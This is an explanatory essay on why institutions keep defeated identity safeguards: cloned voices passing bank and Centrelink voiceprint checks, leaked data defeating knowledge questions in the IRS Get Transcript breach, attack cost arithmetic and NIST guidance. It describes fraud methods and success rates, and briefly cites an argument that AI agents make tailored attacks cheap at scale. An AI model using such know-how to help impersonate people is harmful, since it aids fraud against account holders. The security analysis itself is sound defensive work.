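# Why institutions keep safeguards that technological progress has already defeated

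## What does it mean for a safeguard to depend on what others cannot do?

In February 2023 Joseph Cox, a reporter for Vice, called the automated phone line of Lloyds Bank in the UK, entered his date of birth and played a synthetic copy of his own voice saying "my voice is my password". The system let him see his balance and recent transactions. He had made the copy with a free online service, using about five minutes of recorded speech.

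A safeguard, such as the voice check that Cox got past, is a check, rule or barrier intended to stop a harmful act or make it not worth attempting. Many safeguards work only as long as other people, or their software, cannot do some particular thing. A belief about what attackers, software or AI models cannot do is a capability assumption. The Lloyds voice check relied on the assumption that only the customer could produce the customer's voice. On its website, the bank compared a voice to a fingerprint and said that its system analysed over 100 vocal characteristics. Even if both claims were true, the assumption could still be false, because a program that copies a voice well enough also copies those characteristics.

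After a safeguard's assumption fails, the safeguard stays in use until somebody at the institution decides to withdraw it. Until then, callers keep saying the phrase and the software keeps comparing voices. The retirement lag is the time between a public demonstration that a safeguard fails and its withdrawal, and it can be long. In July 2025, more than two years after Cox's call, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told a Federal Reserve conference that some financial institutions apparently still accepted a voice as proof of identity, which he called "a crazy thing to still be doing" (Fortune, 2025).

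Keeping a defeated safeguard may be more reasonable than it sounds, because it can still give some protection, called its residual value, after its original assumption has failed. Lloyds told Vice that it had seen no fraud against its customers using synthetic voices, and that its voice check had significantly reduced phone banking fraud. The bank had an obvious interest in saying so, but the claim is plausible, because a thief who has bought a list of names and birth dates but has no recordings of the customers still fails the voice check.

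### Four safeguards and the jobs they do

Most identity checks are either authentication, which checks that a returning user is the person who holds the account, or identity proofing, which checks who a person is when they first open one. *Digital Identity Guidelines* (Temoshok, Proud-Madruga and colleagues, 2025), the main US government guidance on the subject, defines authentication more narrowly, as the user proving that they possess and control something the service has already tied to the account, such as a password or a device holding a cryptographic key.

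When authentication fails, a stranger gets into an existing customer's account, whereas a failure of identity proofing lets a stranger open a new account in the name of someone who may never have dealt with the institution and so would have no statements to check.

A voiceprint, a stored mathematical model of a person's voice, is used for authentication. A photograph of a passport or driving licence, submitted online, is mostly used for identity proofing. Knowledge-based verification, which asks for personal facts such as a past address, has been used for both. A CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to be easy for people and hard for software, does neither, because a correct answer shows at best that the visitor is human, without showing which human. CAPTCHAs are so common that the comment form under NIST's *Let’s get Digital! Updated Digital Identity Guidelines are Here!*, the official announcement of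 the guidance just mentioned, has one.

### How an assumption stops being true

Voiceprints and CAPTCHAs fail because machines learn a skill. The designers picked tasks that software did badly, speaking in a particular person's voice or reading distorted text, and treated success as evidence of a person. Recordings of people's voices were never secret, so a voiceprint depended on the difficulty of turning a recording into new speech. Once software can do that, a pass is much weaker evidence, even though the check's inputs and threshold haven't changed.

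Knowledge questions fail because secret data becomes public, which can happen even if machines become no more capable. In *Enabling Mission Delivery through Improved Identity, Credential, and Access Management*, a White House budget office memorandum to federal agencies, Vought (2019) noted that social media and data breaches had made personal information more widely available. This failure is also hard to undo, because a customer can change a stolen password but not the street she lived on in 2009.

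Checks that rely on images of identity documents fail mainly in a different way, because forgery becomes much easier. A patient forger with image-editing software could already produce a passable picture of a driving licence. The time and skill each fake required protected institutions, because few people would make one to open a small account. Software that generates such images on request removes most of that work.

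Zhuo, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack*, describe the same change in computer security at large. They argue that for more than a decade, skilled human labour was so scarce that defenders could assume no attacker could afford to tailor an attack to every target. Attackers either concentrated on a few valuable victims or sent the same crude attack to everybody. AI agents, meaning models that carry out long tasks with little supervision, can probe thousands of systems and adapt to each one, and they pay for themselves even if only a small share of their attacks succeed. This is a position paper with a mostly economic argument, but it identifies why a fall in cost is easy to miss, which is that it doesn't make anything possible that was impossible before.

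Each of the four cases involves more than one kind of change, and the sorting above goes by what changed most. For example, human mimics could imitate voices, one at a time, long before software could, so voice cloning gave machines a new ability and also made an old trick easier.

### What an attack costs and earns

All of these failures show up in one piece of arithmetic. An attack pays on average when

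p × V > c

where p is the chance that an attempt succeeds, V is the prize and c is the cost of the attempt. Herley (2014), in *Security, Cybercrime, and Scale*, puts the condition as average gain exceeding cost, and is strict about what goes into each side. The gain is an average over every attempt, including the failures. The cost includes finding a victim in the first place and turning access into money afterwards.

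The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose that the prize is $200, one attempt in a hundred succeeds, and each attempt costs $5. The attacker takes in an average of $2 per attempt, for a net loss of $3. Now suppose that the safeguard stays the same, but 60% of attempts succeed and each costs ten cents. The attacker then takes in an average of $120 per attempt and keeps nearly all of it. The two middle rows of the table show what happens when only the success rate or only the cost changes.

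| Chance of success (p) | Cost of an attempt (c) | Average result when V = $200 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | $5.00 | loses $3.00 |
| 60% | $5.00 | gains $115.00 |
| 1% | $0.10 | gains $1.90 |
| 60% | $0.10 | gains $119.90 |

A new skill mostly raises p. Leaked answers also raise p, and they lower c for anyone who can buy them in bulk. A collapse in cost lowers c but may leave p unchanged, as in the third row. The safeguard there still stops 99 attempts out of 100, so an institution that looked only at its success rate would see nothing wrong. But the attacker breaks even when p equals c divided by V, which is one success in 40 when an attempt costs $5 and one in 2,000 when it costs ten cents.

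Institutions also tend to measure the wrong p. The usual figure for a biometric check is the false match rate, which is how often the system accepts a different person who isn't trying to imitate the account holder. The authentication volume of NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025) requires a rate of one in 10,000 or better, and warns that this figure leaves out active impersonation. In *Vulnerabilities of Audio-Based Biometric Authentication Systems Against Deepfake Speech Synthesis*, Hong, Jiang and colleagues (2026) set a laboratory system to that rate and got cloned voices past it in 43% to 83% of attempts, depending on the cloning software, so the 60% in the example is plausible.

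Cost per attempt also determines who gets attacked. Herley separates scalable attacks, where doubling the number of victims adds little to the total cost, from attacks whose cost rises in proportion to the number of victims. Spam is scalable. When he wrote, finding out where somebody went to high school to answer a security question was not, because a person had to research each victim separately. Florêncio and Herley (2011), in *Where Do All the Attacks Go?*, had used this point to explain why most internet users came to no harm in a given year despite poor defences. Knowing the name of a customer's dog might open the occasional bank account, but learning a million dogs' names would cost far more than the accounts would yield. That argument was sound when people did the research, but it weakens as software takes over more of the work.

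The difficulty of finding worthwhile victims also protected people. In one of Herley's examples, only one person in 10,000 is worth attacking, and the attacker needs one attempt in 20 to succeed. He therefore needs a visible sign that is 500 times as common among worthwhile targets as among everyone else, and such signs are rare. If the cost of an attempt falls fiftyfold, as in the table, and the prize stays the same, he needs only one success in 1,000, so a sign that is ten times as common is enough. People who were not worth attacking before become worth attacking, even though they have done nothing differently.

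V is what the thief can keep, which is usually much less than the account balance. Herley points out that banks reverse most fraudulent transfers once they discover them, so thieves need intermediaries to pass the money on before that happens, and intermediaries are hard to recruit. A bank can therefore keep a weak check and reduce V instead, for instance by delaying large transfers. The inequality also applies only to attackers who want money. A stalker or a spy may spend far more to gain access than any account holds, so a safeguard that is good enough against thieves can be useless to the person who most needs it.

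### From laboratory result to withdrawal

Asking when a safeguard failed rarely gets a single date. It helps to separate five events:

- a laboratory result, in which researchers defeat a system under conditions they control;
- a demonstration on a live system, such as Cox's call;
- criminal use;
- prohibition in a standard;
- withdrawal by the institution.

They need not happen in this order, and some may never happen at all.

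The events also differ in what they prove. A laboratory result shows that the skill exists, but it is little evidence of what would happen on a real phone line, where there is noise, a limit on attempts and perhaps a suspicious member of staff. A live demonstration shows that the attack works under those conditions, but only for one system on one day. Cox had an advantage in his test that a thief would lack, because he could record clean speech from the victim at will, and the bank still rejected him several times before he adjusted the audio and got through. Criminal use matters most and is the hardest to put a date on. A bank that reports none may have had none, or it may be unable to tell a cloned voice from a customer's. Prohibition has an exact date, but it applies only to those who have to follow the standard.

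The retirement lag is the time between a public demonstration that a safeguard can be defeated and the safeguard's retirement. Its length depends on whether it is measured from a demonstration in the laboratory or from one on the live system. Using the earlier laboratory date makes an institution look slower, but a laboratory demonstration is weaker evidence that the safeguard has been defeated in practice.

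### NIST and its identity guidelines

The standard that matters most for these safeguards is the *Digital Identity Guidelines*, usually called SP 800-63, from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). NIST is an agency of the US Department of Commerce that writes security standards and guidelines for federal information systems, apart from national security systems. The four volumes of the guidelines cover risk management, identity proofing, authentication, and federation, which is the passing of a login from one system to another. NIST made major revisions in 2017 and July 2025. The 2025 text rules out both voice comparison and knowledge questions as means of authentication.

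NIST's guidelines bind federal agencies because the White House requires agencies to follow them. Vought's 2019 memorandum told agencies to implement the 2017 version and any that followed it. *Scaling Use of Login.gov to Deliver a Universal Sign-on for Public Services* (Vought, 2026) treats that policy as still in force and gives agencies 240 days, until late April 2027, to put their public online services through the risk assessment in the new version. Even so, Temoshok and colleagues describe their approach as based on risk rather than compliance, and they let an agency replace a prescribed control with an alternative that suits its mission and users.

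Outside the federal government, the SP 800-63 guidelines are voluntary and do not by themselves require a private bank to do anything, in the US or elsewhere. Other organisations still use them. The Kantara Initiative, which runs a certification programme based on them, has published criteria for the 2025 version, according to Biometric Update's *Kantara updates digital identity certification criteria for latest NIST revision*.

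NIST is also slow to revise the guidelines, and the technology changed while it was writing. By NIST's count, the 2025 revision took almost four years, two public drafts and nearly 6,000 comments. In FedScoop's *NIST’s final digital identity guidance could open door for new tech*, Ryan Galluzzo, who leads the agency's digital identity programme, explained that the drafts had covered people who wear a mask or hold up a photograph in front of a camera, but not injection attacks, in which the attacker bypasses the camera and feeds fabricated images straight into the system. NIST added a section on injection attacks only after the second draft, published in 2024.

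## Why do institutions still accept voiceprints that can be cloned?

In July 2025, Temoshok and colleagues wrote in NIST's guidelines that biometric comparison based on voice "SHALL NOT be used". Services Australia runs Centrelink, which pays the country's welfare benefits. On its web page *Create your voiceprint*, last updated on 9 November 2026, the agency still invited people to enrol and called a voiceprint "secure, accurate and reliable". NIST's rule doesn't bind the agency, but a cloned voice works the same way in Australia as in the United States. Whether "secure" is accurate depends on what a voice check measures.

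### How a phone line recognises a caller

A Centrelink caller enrols by entering a customer number and saying "In Australia, my voice identifies me" three times. Centrelink confirms the caller's identity through a temporary PIN or a member of staff. Other systems need no set phrase. Amazon Connect Voice ID, a call-centre product from Amazon Web Services (AWS), collected 30 seconds of speech from ordinary conversation. According to AWS's *Use real-time caller authentication with Voice ID in Connect Customer*, a member of staff first confirmed the caller's identity by existing means, such as asking for a mother's maiden name. Any weakness in the identity check before enrolment therefore weakens the voiceprint too, since a thief who knew the maiden name could enrol his own voice.

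Software then turns the recording into a long list of numbers, which is the voiceprint. Modern systems do this with a neural network that has learned from a large collection of voices which features distinguish one speaker from another, according to Kamel, Sood and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Threats Against Voice Authentication and Anti-Spoofing Systems*. When the customer calls again, the software makes a second list from the new speech and calculates how alike the two lists are. A common measure is cosine similarity:

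s = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

where a is the stored voiceprint and b is the list from the new call. The score s is 1 if the two lists point in exactly the same direction and near 0 if they have nothing in common. The system accepts the caller if the score reaches a set value, the acceptance threshold.

Nobody says a phrase the same way twice, and phone lines add noise, so even genuine callers get a range of scores. A higher threshold lets in fewer strangers but turns away more customers (Bonastre, Delgado and colleagues, 2021, *Benchmarking and challenges in security and privacy for voice biometrics*). Amazon let call centres set any threshold from 0 to 100 (AWS, *AuthenticationConfiguration*).

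Testers measure the false match rate with strangers who speak in their own voices, which Temoshok and colleagues call a "zero-effort impostor attempt". A rate of one in 10,000 therefore describes how much people's natural voices differ, and would be the same if cloning software did not exist.

Making a voiceprint system better at telling people apart doesn't keep clones out, because a good clone sounds like the customer. *Same Speaker, Not Human* (2026) finds the same gap in forensic work, where examiners calculate how much more probable the evidence is if two recordings come from one speaker than if they come from two. The results for modern clones overlapped with those for genuine recordings. There were only four genuine recordings, but the explanation is general. The calculation measures whose voice it is, and the examiners' procedure had no separate calibrated test of whether a human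 had produced the speech.

### How often clones get through

Researchers knew that synthetic voices could fool voiceprint systems before cloning became cheap. Bonastre and colleagues reported equal error rates for speech from a 2019 research competition. The equal error rate is the error rate at the threshold where a system wrongly accepts impostors as often as it wrongly rejects genuine speakers. It was 2.5% against ordinary strangers and over 50%, no better than chance, against the most effective synthetic voices. They warned against reading too much into the second figure, which doesn't account for how rare such attacks may be among real calls.

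Developers responded with detectors that look for traces of synthesis in the sound. In 2023 Andre Kassis and Urs Hengartner, computer scientists at the University of Waterloo in Canada, showed that an attacker could remove those traces. According to the University of Waterloo's *How secure are voice authentication systems really?*, their method beat some of the less sophisticated systems 99% of the time within six tries. Against Amazon Connect it succeeded 10% of the time in a single four-second attack, and over 40% of the time in less than 30 seconds. Five independent tries with a 10% chance each would succeed at least once 41% of the time, so repetition may explain much of the increase, and a strict limit on attempts would have made the attack less effective.

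The January 2026 experiment by Hong and colleagues used clones with no such treatment. They trained three free, open-source cloning programs on 20 minutes of real speech from each of 50 Mandarin speakers, half of them women. Each program then produced 20 minutes of new speech in each voice. They tested the clones against a speaker recognition system that used ECAPA-TDNN, a current design, with its threshold set so that it wrongly accepted one stranger in 10,000.

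| Cloning program | How it works | Training time per voice | Average similarity to the real speaker | Clones accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-SoVITS | reads out typed text | about 10 minutes | 0.598 | 56.2% |
| Bert-VITS2 | reads out typed text | about 2 hours | 0.679 | 82.7% |
| RVC | converts one person's speech into another's voice | about 2 hours | 0.558 | 43.1% |

Two genuine recordings of the same person typically score between 0.6 and 0.8, so the average Bert-VITS2 clone scores within the real customer's normal range. If a bank raised its threshold enough to stop most of those clones, it would also turn away many customers.

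The attacker needed up to two hours on a single graphics processor, paid no licence fees, and had to find recordings of the victim. That is little work for a thief with a particular victim in mind, but it must be repeated for each victim. Commercial services can be quicker. Hong and colleagues estimated that ElevenLabs, the service Cox used on Lloyds, costs about $0.73 a voice, but they did not include it in this test.

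They trained the recognition system themselves, although their abstract describes the systems they defeated as commercial. The test also involved no phone line, so the percentages are not estimates of how often a thief would get past a bank's voice check. The real rate could be lower, because a phone line might spoil some clones, or higher, because a real attacker can adjust a clone that fails and call again.

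### The calls to Lloyds and Centrelink

The live tests of 2023 are much less precise, but they used real phone lines and commercial software. Cox wrote in Vice that he got past Lloyds' voice check after some tweaks, which took patience but no expertise. For example, he gave the cloning service a longer text to read, which made the rhythm of the speech more natural.

Lloyds replied that it was deploying countermeasures, that fraudsters found other methods more attractive, and that its voice check was more secure than traditional knowledge-based authentication. TD Bank, Chase and Wells Fargo, which advertised similar services, did not respond to Cox's questions. Cox wrote that, while such fraud was rare, most customers were probably better off with the voice check, though public figures with many recordings online might not be.

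The following month a journalist at Guardian Australia got into his own Centrelink account with a free cloning tool, four minutes of audio and his customer reference number. That number is not public, but it appears in Centrelink's letters, and people do not guard it as they would a password. Cyber Daily's *Free voice AI can be used for Centrelink fraud* reported that 3.8 million Centrelink customers and over 7.1 million Australian Taxation Office customers had used the voiceprint service by the end of February 2023. Both bodies used software from Nuance, which Microsoft owns. In the 2021–22 financial year Centrelink's system checked voices on 56,000 calls each working day, 39% of the calls to its main business numbers.

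The Centrelink result is the more worrying of the two, both because of the numbers and because the voiceprint there has replaced other checks instead of adding to them. Services Australia tells callers that with a voiceprint they don't need to remember a PIN or answer security questions.

Services Australia stood by the system. Its website said the software included liveness detection, which tests whether a real person is speaking, according to Biometric Update's *AI tools make layering technologies a requirement for voice authentication*. In 2023 the agency also assured customers, in a passage that Cyber Daily quoted, that the system could tell when someone was pretending to be them or using a recording. The November 2026 page repeats this assurance almost word for word. The agency may well have improved the software since 2023, but the page gives no test results and mentions impostors and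 recordings but not synthetic speech.

### Who accepts a voice in 2026

The Australian Taxation Office (ATO) also still enrols callers. Its *Privacy notice* (January 2026) says that those who decline will have to answer a series of questions every time they call. According to the notice, the office also sometimes creates voiceprints to deal with suspected unauthorised access to tax records. Amazon's product had a similar feature, which compared callers with a watchlist of known fraudsters. Cloning weakens this use too, because a thief who speaks through a clone no longer sounds like himself.

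In Britain, a customer of first direct, a brand of HSBC, complained that its Voice ID system struggled with regional accents and that he had never agreed to have his voice recorded. The Financial Ombudsman Service, which settles disputes between consumers and financial firms, rejected the complaint in early 2026. The ombudsman reasoned in *DRN-5929733* that Voice ID makes banking more secure because it "cannot be guessed or imitated like a password or PIN". This is close to backwards, because thieves can imitate a voice but have to guess or steal a PIN. The dispute was not about cloning, so the ombudsman had no particular reason to look into it. Still, the ombudsman gave an assumption that Cox had publicly disproved three years earlier as one reason for finding the bank's reliance on Voice ID fair.

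Other institutions adopted voice checks after the 2023 demonstrations. Bank of Ireland announced in 2024 that it would spend more than €34 million on its phone and customer-management systems, including voice biometrics. Biometric Update's *Bank of Ireland to introduce voice biometrics to authentication for phone interactions* lists better fraud protection and shorter waits as the expected benefits.

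Microsoft is also selling voice authentication again. In August 2026, its *Use voice biometrics to authenticate for increased security* (2026) announced the feature for Dynamics 365 Contact Center, the company's call-centre software, with a general release planned for 15 September. It promised less fraud and lower staff costs. A second Microsoft notice, a day later, announced a public preview from 31 August. Both notices describe one-time passwords as optional.

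Altman's complaint in July 2025 that some financial institutions still accepted voiceprints was therefore still current. Lichtenberg (2025), in *AI's voice mimicking software is so powerful that Sam Altman is terrified*, reported that Altman told Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, he was terrified that a voiceprint could be enough "to move a lot of money". He said AI had "fully defeated" voiceprints. Bowman replied that regulators and OpenAI might think about working on the problem together.

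Altman was in a good position to know what cloning software could do, because OpenAI had built some. In April 2024, before releasing its own tool, the company advised businesses to phase out voice-based authentication. But his phrase "fully defeated" overstates the evidence. In the experiment by Hong and colleagues, the least successful program failed more than half the time, and a thief still needs a recording of the customer to clone their voice.

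Regulators outside NIST have mostly asked questions. By early 2024, US senators had asked large banks how they planned to deal with deepfake voice fraud, according to the ABA Banking Journal (2024). Kamel and colleagues note that European regulators have questioned whether a voice alone meets the legal standard for authenticating payments.

The clearest withdrawals have come from suppliers. AWS stopped taking new customers for Voice ID in May 2025 and set 20 May 2026 as the end of support. Two months after AWS's announcement, Google removed all references to its own product, Speaker ID, from its website. There is little evidence that cloning prompted either decision. AWS told customers only that it had decided "after careful consideration", and CRN's *AWS Ending Support For These 10 Services* lists Voice ID among the ten.

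Matt Smallman, a consultant interviewed in *AWS & Google Have Left the Voice Biometrics Market, Microsoft Is Retreating* (Mitchell, 2025), gave mainly commercial reasons for AWS's and Google's departures. He said their products were cheap but lacked features that large banks needed, including synthetic speech detection, and never became established in the market. He added that the reputational risk of a break-in grew as synthetic speech became harder to detect, which made it easier for both companies to leave.

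Institutions can keep using voice authentication after a supplier drops its product. AWS recommended that its customers move to Pindrop, another voice authentication company, and they could take their callers' enrolled voice data with them, according to Biometric Update's *Amazon to end support for voice biometrics, recommends Pindrop*. A bank that did so would still accept voices, only through a different supplier. The banks and advisers in American Banker's *Banks tighten ID checks as AI deepfakes get better*, from mid-2025, likewise talk about adding further checks, and a director at Stearns Bank argued explicitly against abandoning biometrics.

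### The case for keeping voice checks

Part of the case for voiceprints is the time they save, which has nothing to do with security. If each of Centrelink's 56,000 daily voice checks saved half a minute, which is a guess, the agency would save about 467 hours of call time each working day. David Shoebridge, a Greens senator, told Cyber Daily that the government's main objective was cutting costs. That may be so, but callers save the time as well.

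A voice check also helps people who cannot reliably remember a PIN, and it works on any phone. Bonastre and colleagues point out that a voice may be the only biometric available on a call. But noise, illness and bad connections cause the system to reject genuine customers, who then typically fall back on PINs or security questions, as Kamel and colleagues describe. A thief whose clone fails may be able to do the same.

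Defenders can also say, as Lloyds did, that they have seen no thefts of this kind. Two famous losses to cloned voices do not contradict them, because in each case the voice deceived an employee, not a voiceprint system. *The voice fraud threat to banking* (Goldstein and Sattar, 2026) opens with a finance worker who transferred $25 million after a call from a fake chief financial officer, and Kamel and colleagues list a theft of €220,000 from a British energy company in 2019. But outsiders cannot check the defenders' claims, because banks rarely publish the results of their internal audits.

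The technical defence is to detect synthetic speech, which voice matching does not do. Hong and colleagues also built a detector, and its equal error rate was 0.83% on clones from the programs it had trained on but 24.84% on speech from eight systems that were new to it. The second test was small, with 169 synthetic recordings and 157 real ones, but *Joint Optimization of Speaker and Spoof Detectors for Spoofing-Robust Automatic Speaker Verification* (2025) also reports error rates that varied widely between attacks. It tested a system that combines voice matching with detection. In one configuration, the system's error rate was between 1% and 3% on seven attacks, about 9% on two more and 22% on another.

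Phone audio makes detection harder still, according to Goldstein and Sattar, who work for a company that sells fraud detection. This problem looks more tractable than detecting voices cloned by programs that don't exist yet, because developers can collect noise in advance and train on it. Background noise raised the error of Hong and colleagues' detector from 0.83% to 16.24%, but training it on noisy recordings brought the error down to 2.55%.

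Even small error rates affect many callers on a busy phone line. If Centrelink ran its 56,000 daily calls through such a detector, it would wrongly flag about 465 genuine callers a day at an error rate of 0.83%, and nearly 14,000 at 24.84%. For comparison, Goldstein and Sattar cite a figure of roughly one banking call in 750 flagged as potentially fraudulent, which would be about 75 calls a day at that volume. An agency could make the detector less sensitive to flag fewer genuine callers, but then more clones would get through.

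Even where a product includes a detector, the institution may not be using it. AWS's *VoiceSpoofingRisk* shows that Amazon's system scored spoofing risk separately from the voice match. The system returned that score only if the call centre had switched on fraud detection.

Banks most often argue that a voiceprint is only one of several security checks. Wells Fargo told KQED, in *Why does my bank want my voice to login*, that a customer's voice alone does not give access to an account. Jim Mortensen, an adviser at the research firm Datos Insights, told American Banker that banks should combine voice with a PIN or a security question, and with signals such as how the customer types.

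A voiceprint adds much less to a second check when the thief has cloned the customer's voice. Suppose the second check stops 99 thieves in 100 and the two checks fail independently. For thieves who use their own voices, adding a voiceprint with a false match rate of one in 10,000 cuts the chance of success from one in 100 to one in a million. For thieves whose clones pass 56.2% of the time, as the GPT-SoVITS clones did, it cuts the chance only to about one in 178. Nearly all the protection then comes from the second check, which for Cox was a date of birth and for the Guardian's journalist was a number that Centrelink prints on its letters.

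Temoshok and colleagues accept layering in principle, but they permit biometrics such as faces and fingerprints only alongside a physical device that the customer has. They also prefer the comparison to happen on the customer's device, because a central system is open to attacks on a larger scale. A phone line that compares voices centrally and asks for a customer number meets neither the requirement nor the preference.

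An institution that gave up voice checks would have to replace them, and registering a device for every caller is slow and leaves some people out. Lloyds compared its voice check with knowledge-based authentication, and it may well have been right that the voice check was better. The ATO already uses a series of questions as the alternative to a voiceprint, so if it withdrew voiceprints, its callers would go back to answering those questions.

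## Why do knowledge questions survive after the answers have leaked?

Knowledge-based verification, the older method that voiceprints were partly meant to replace, assumes that only the right person knows the answers. Customers set some answers in advance, such as the name of a first pet or the city where they were born. Websites use these questions mainly to let people back in after they forget a password. Other questions come from a credit file, the record of loans, cards and addresses that a credit bureau keeps on a person. Customers don't have to set these up, so an agency can use them for identity proofing with someone it has never dealt with.

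In *Data Protection* (2019), the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, describes how the credit-file version works. An applicant enters a name, address, date of birth and Social Security number on a government website. These details only establish which person the applicant claims to be. The website sends them to a credit bureau, whose software generates multiple-choice questions about that person's lenders, mortgage, credit cards or past addresses. The bureau compares the applicant's answers with the file and returns a pass or a fail. The agency never sees the file, but it decides how many questions to ask and how many correct answers to require.

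### Answers that other people guess and owners forget

In 2009 the four most popular webmail providers, AOL, Google, Microsoft and Yahoo, all relied on personal questions to reset passwords. For *It's no secret*, Schechter, Brush and Egelman (2009) asked people to answer the providers' questions and then asked their acquaintances to guess the answers. According to *Are Your “Secret Questions” Too Easily Answered?*, the study involved 130 people. Acquaintances the participants trusted guessed correctly 28% of the time, and those they did not trust guessed correctly 17% of the time. That is a high success rate for somebody a user would not want reading their email, such as a former partner.

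A thief who will take any account doesn't need to know the victims, because he can try the most common answers on everybody. In *Secrets, Lies, and Account Recovery*, Bonneau and colleagues (2015) studied the answers that Google's users had given, the first large data set of its kind, and found them far less secure than user-chosen passwords. CBS News reported that an attacker with ten tries had a 6.9% chance of guessing a user's city of birth and a 14.6% chance of guessing their father's middle name.

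In a survey, 37% of users who admitted giving false answers to knowledge questions said they did so to make the answers harder to guess. But they lied in such predictable ways that, overall, their answers became easier to guess.

Asking for both the city and the middle name cut an attacker's chance of guessing correctly within ten tries to 1%. These were two of the easiest answers to remember, and at least three-quarters of users recalled each one, but only 59% recalled both. Adding a question therefore makes failure more likely for the owner as well as the attacker. On a service with a million accounts, requiring both answers would still let an attacker into about 10,000 accounts, and it would lock out about 410,000 owners if everyone needed to reset a password.

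Better questions don't solve this. Schechter and colleagues found that people were less likely to choose questions with hard-to-guess answers, and less likely to remember the answers if they did, according to Dark Reading's *Study: 'Secret Security Questions' Can Be Guessed By Insiders*.

Public figures are more exposed than most people. In 2008 an attacker got into the Yahoo account of Sarah Palin, then a candidate for US vice president, by answering questions that included her date of birth and where she met her husband. The slides for *Secrets, Lies, and Account Recovery* mention the case, but also explain that guessing at scale is harder in practice than the percentages suggest, because most companies limit the number of attempts and, at Google, a correct answer was not enough to recover an account.

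Credit-file questions involve the same trade-off. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agency asks four questions with four options each. Someone guessing at random gets all four right once in 256 tries, while the file's owner, who gets each question right nine times in ten, passes 66% of the time. If the agency forgives one mistake, the owner passes 95% of the time, but the random guesser's chance rises thirteenfold, to about 5%, and a thief who has bought the victim's data has a better chance than that.

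### The attack on Get Transcript

In January 2014 the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax agency, launched Get Transcript, which let taxpayers download their tax records. Users had to confirm an email address, enter five pieces of personal information and then answer "out-of-wallet" questions, which a thief could not answer from the contents of a stolen wallet. In June 2015 the IRS commissioner gave Congress an example, a question about a monthly mortgage or car payment, and called the method "standard within the financial services industry".

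He was testifying because the method had failed. On 26 May the IRS (2015) had announced that criminals had used data from outside the agency to get into about 100,000 taxpayers' accounts. The most useful figures are in *The Internal Revenue Service Did Not Identify and Assist All Individuals Potentially Affected* (2016), a report by TIGTA, the inspector general who oversees the IRS. They cover the first 224,688 attempts that the IRS traced.

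| Step | Attempts | Passed | Failed | Share that passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five pieces of personal information | 224,688 | 151,943 | 72,745 | 68% |
| Out-of-wallet questions | 151,943 | 124,870 | 27,073 | 82% |

The questions, which only the taxpayer should have been able to answer, stopped a smaller share of the attackers than the request for basic details did. This was probably because a thief who had a victim's correct Social Security number and birth date was likely to have much more information about that person.

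Undeliverable email exposed the attackers. On 14 May, IRS security staff noticed that a large number of confirmation messages had bounced and traced them to suspicious internet domains. The agency took the service offline a week later.

In August the IRS added about 220,000 taxpayers to its count of those whose records thieves might have seen. The inspector general (TIGTA) then went through the logs back to the launch, and in February the IRS (2016) added about 390,000 more, bringing the total to roughly 724,000, according to The Tax Adviser. The total is probably too high, because the later searches looked for signs such as one email address opening many accounts, and the IRS pointed out that tax preparers and family members do that too. But 28 of the addresses TIGTA found had each been used to target more than 1,000 accounts, far too many for someone helping their family.

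The IRS believed that thieves wanted the records partly to file convincing false tax returns. Among the accounts in the first group, it identified 34,201 returns as likely identity theft and stopped $119 million in refunds. It paid $62 million on another 22,318 returns that it did not treat as theft, though real taxpayers may have filed many of these. If thieves received all $62 million, they earned about $277 per attempt, enough to buy a good deal of stolen data.

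TIGTA also found that the IRS had rated as low the risk of someone impersonating a taxpayer on Get Transcript. The agency was slow to see that knowledge-based authentication had become less secure in general. The Tax Adviser reported that the inspector general, J. Russell George, told Congress in 2015 that data breaches, free information online and the growth of e-commerce had together weakened it.

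### NIST's rule and the Equifax breach

NIST restricted knowledge questions in June 2017, in the previous version of its guidelines. For identity proofing, the restriction was so indirect that NIST (2022) later had to explain it in a list of frequently asked questions. At the top two of three assurance levels, an applicant needed at least one strong piece of identity evidence, and the agency had to verify the applicant against the strongest piece. A separate table allowed knowledge questions only with weaker evidence. Together these requirements excluded the questions from both levels, except as a supplementary check. NIST conceded that its detailed section on using them "might lead one to believe" they still had an important role.

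NIST stopped accepting security questions as authentication for returning users and barred agencies from using them to reset passwords. It did so because attackers can easily discover many of the answers and because many questions have few possible answers.

Later in 2017, after NIST had issued this rule, Equifax, one of the three national credit bureaus, announced that a breach had compromised the records of at least 145.5 million people in the United States. Thieves could use the data to answer some knowledge questions, as GAO warned, but not others. The hackers took names, Social Security numbers, birth dates, addresses and some driving licence numbers, most of which a website asks for before the questions begin. A thief would need another source for the name of a lender or the size of a car payment, and the Get Transcript thieves had evidently found one two years earlier.

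### Four agencies that kept asking

White House policy gave federal agencies a year to comply, until June 2018. GAO examined six agencies with large public websites and reported in May 2019 that two had dropped the questions. These were the IRS, for Get Transcript, and the General Services Administration, which runs Login.gov, a shared sign-in service for government websites. Both instead checked phone company records to see whether a number belonged to the applicant, then sent a code to that phone. If that failed, they sent a code by post.

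The other four still used the questions, almost a year after the deadline.

| Agency and service | Position in 2019 | Main reasons | What closed GAO's recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), Healthcare.gov | No plan to stop | Alternatives unsuitable for rural users and people without mobile phones; users preferred questions | A plan with time frames |
| Social Security Administration, My Social Security | Aimed to stop in fiscal year 2020, without a detailed plan | Had not found a method that everyone could use | A plan with milestones |
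| Postal Service, Informed Delivery (previews of incoming mail) | Meant to stop, without a date | Cost, coverage, burden on customers, doubts about how much fraud the alternatives would prevent | A replacement that does not use the questions |
| Department of Veterans Affairs, benefits websites | Had added other methods but kept the questions for some users | Relied on a Defense Department login that used them | A plan with milestones |

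CMS had a serious point. Somebody without a smartphone cannot photograph a driving licence and send it in, and showing it in person is hard if the nearest office is hours away. If that person has a credit file, answering a few questions about an old mortgage may be the only quick way to open an account. The alternatives that don't need a phone are slower or more expensive, because sending a code by post delays access to benefits and checking people in person requires staffed offices.

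But credit-file questions exclude people too. Someone who has never borrowed money may have no file for the bureau to draw on, and this is probably more common among people without a passport or a phone contract. CMS also already had an alternative, since it told applicants who failed the questions to mail in their documents for manual review.

Reserving the questions for the people who need them is also difficult. If a website offers them to anyone who claims to have no phone, thieves will make the same claim. The 2025 guidelines by Temoshok and colleagues therefore require an identity service to design its different ways of verifying identity to give comparable assurance.

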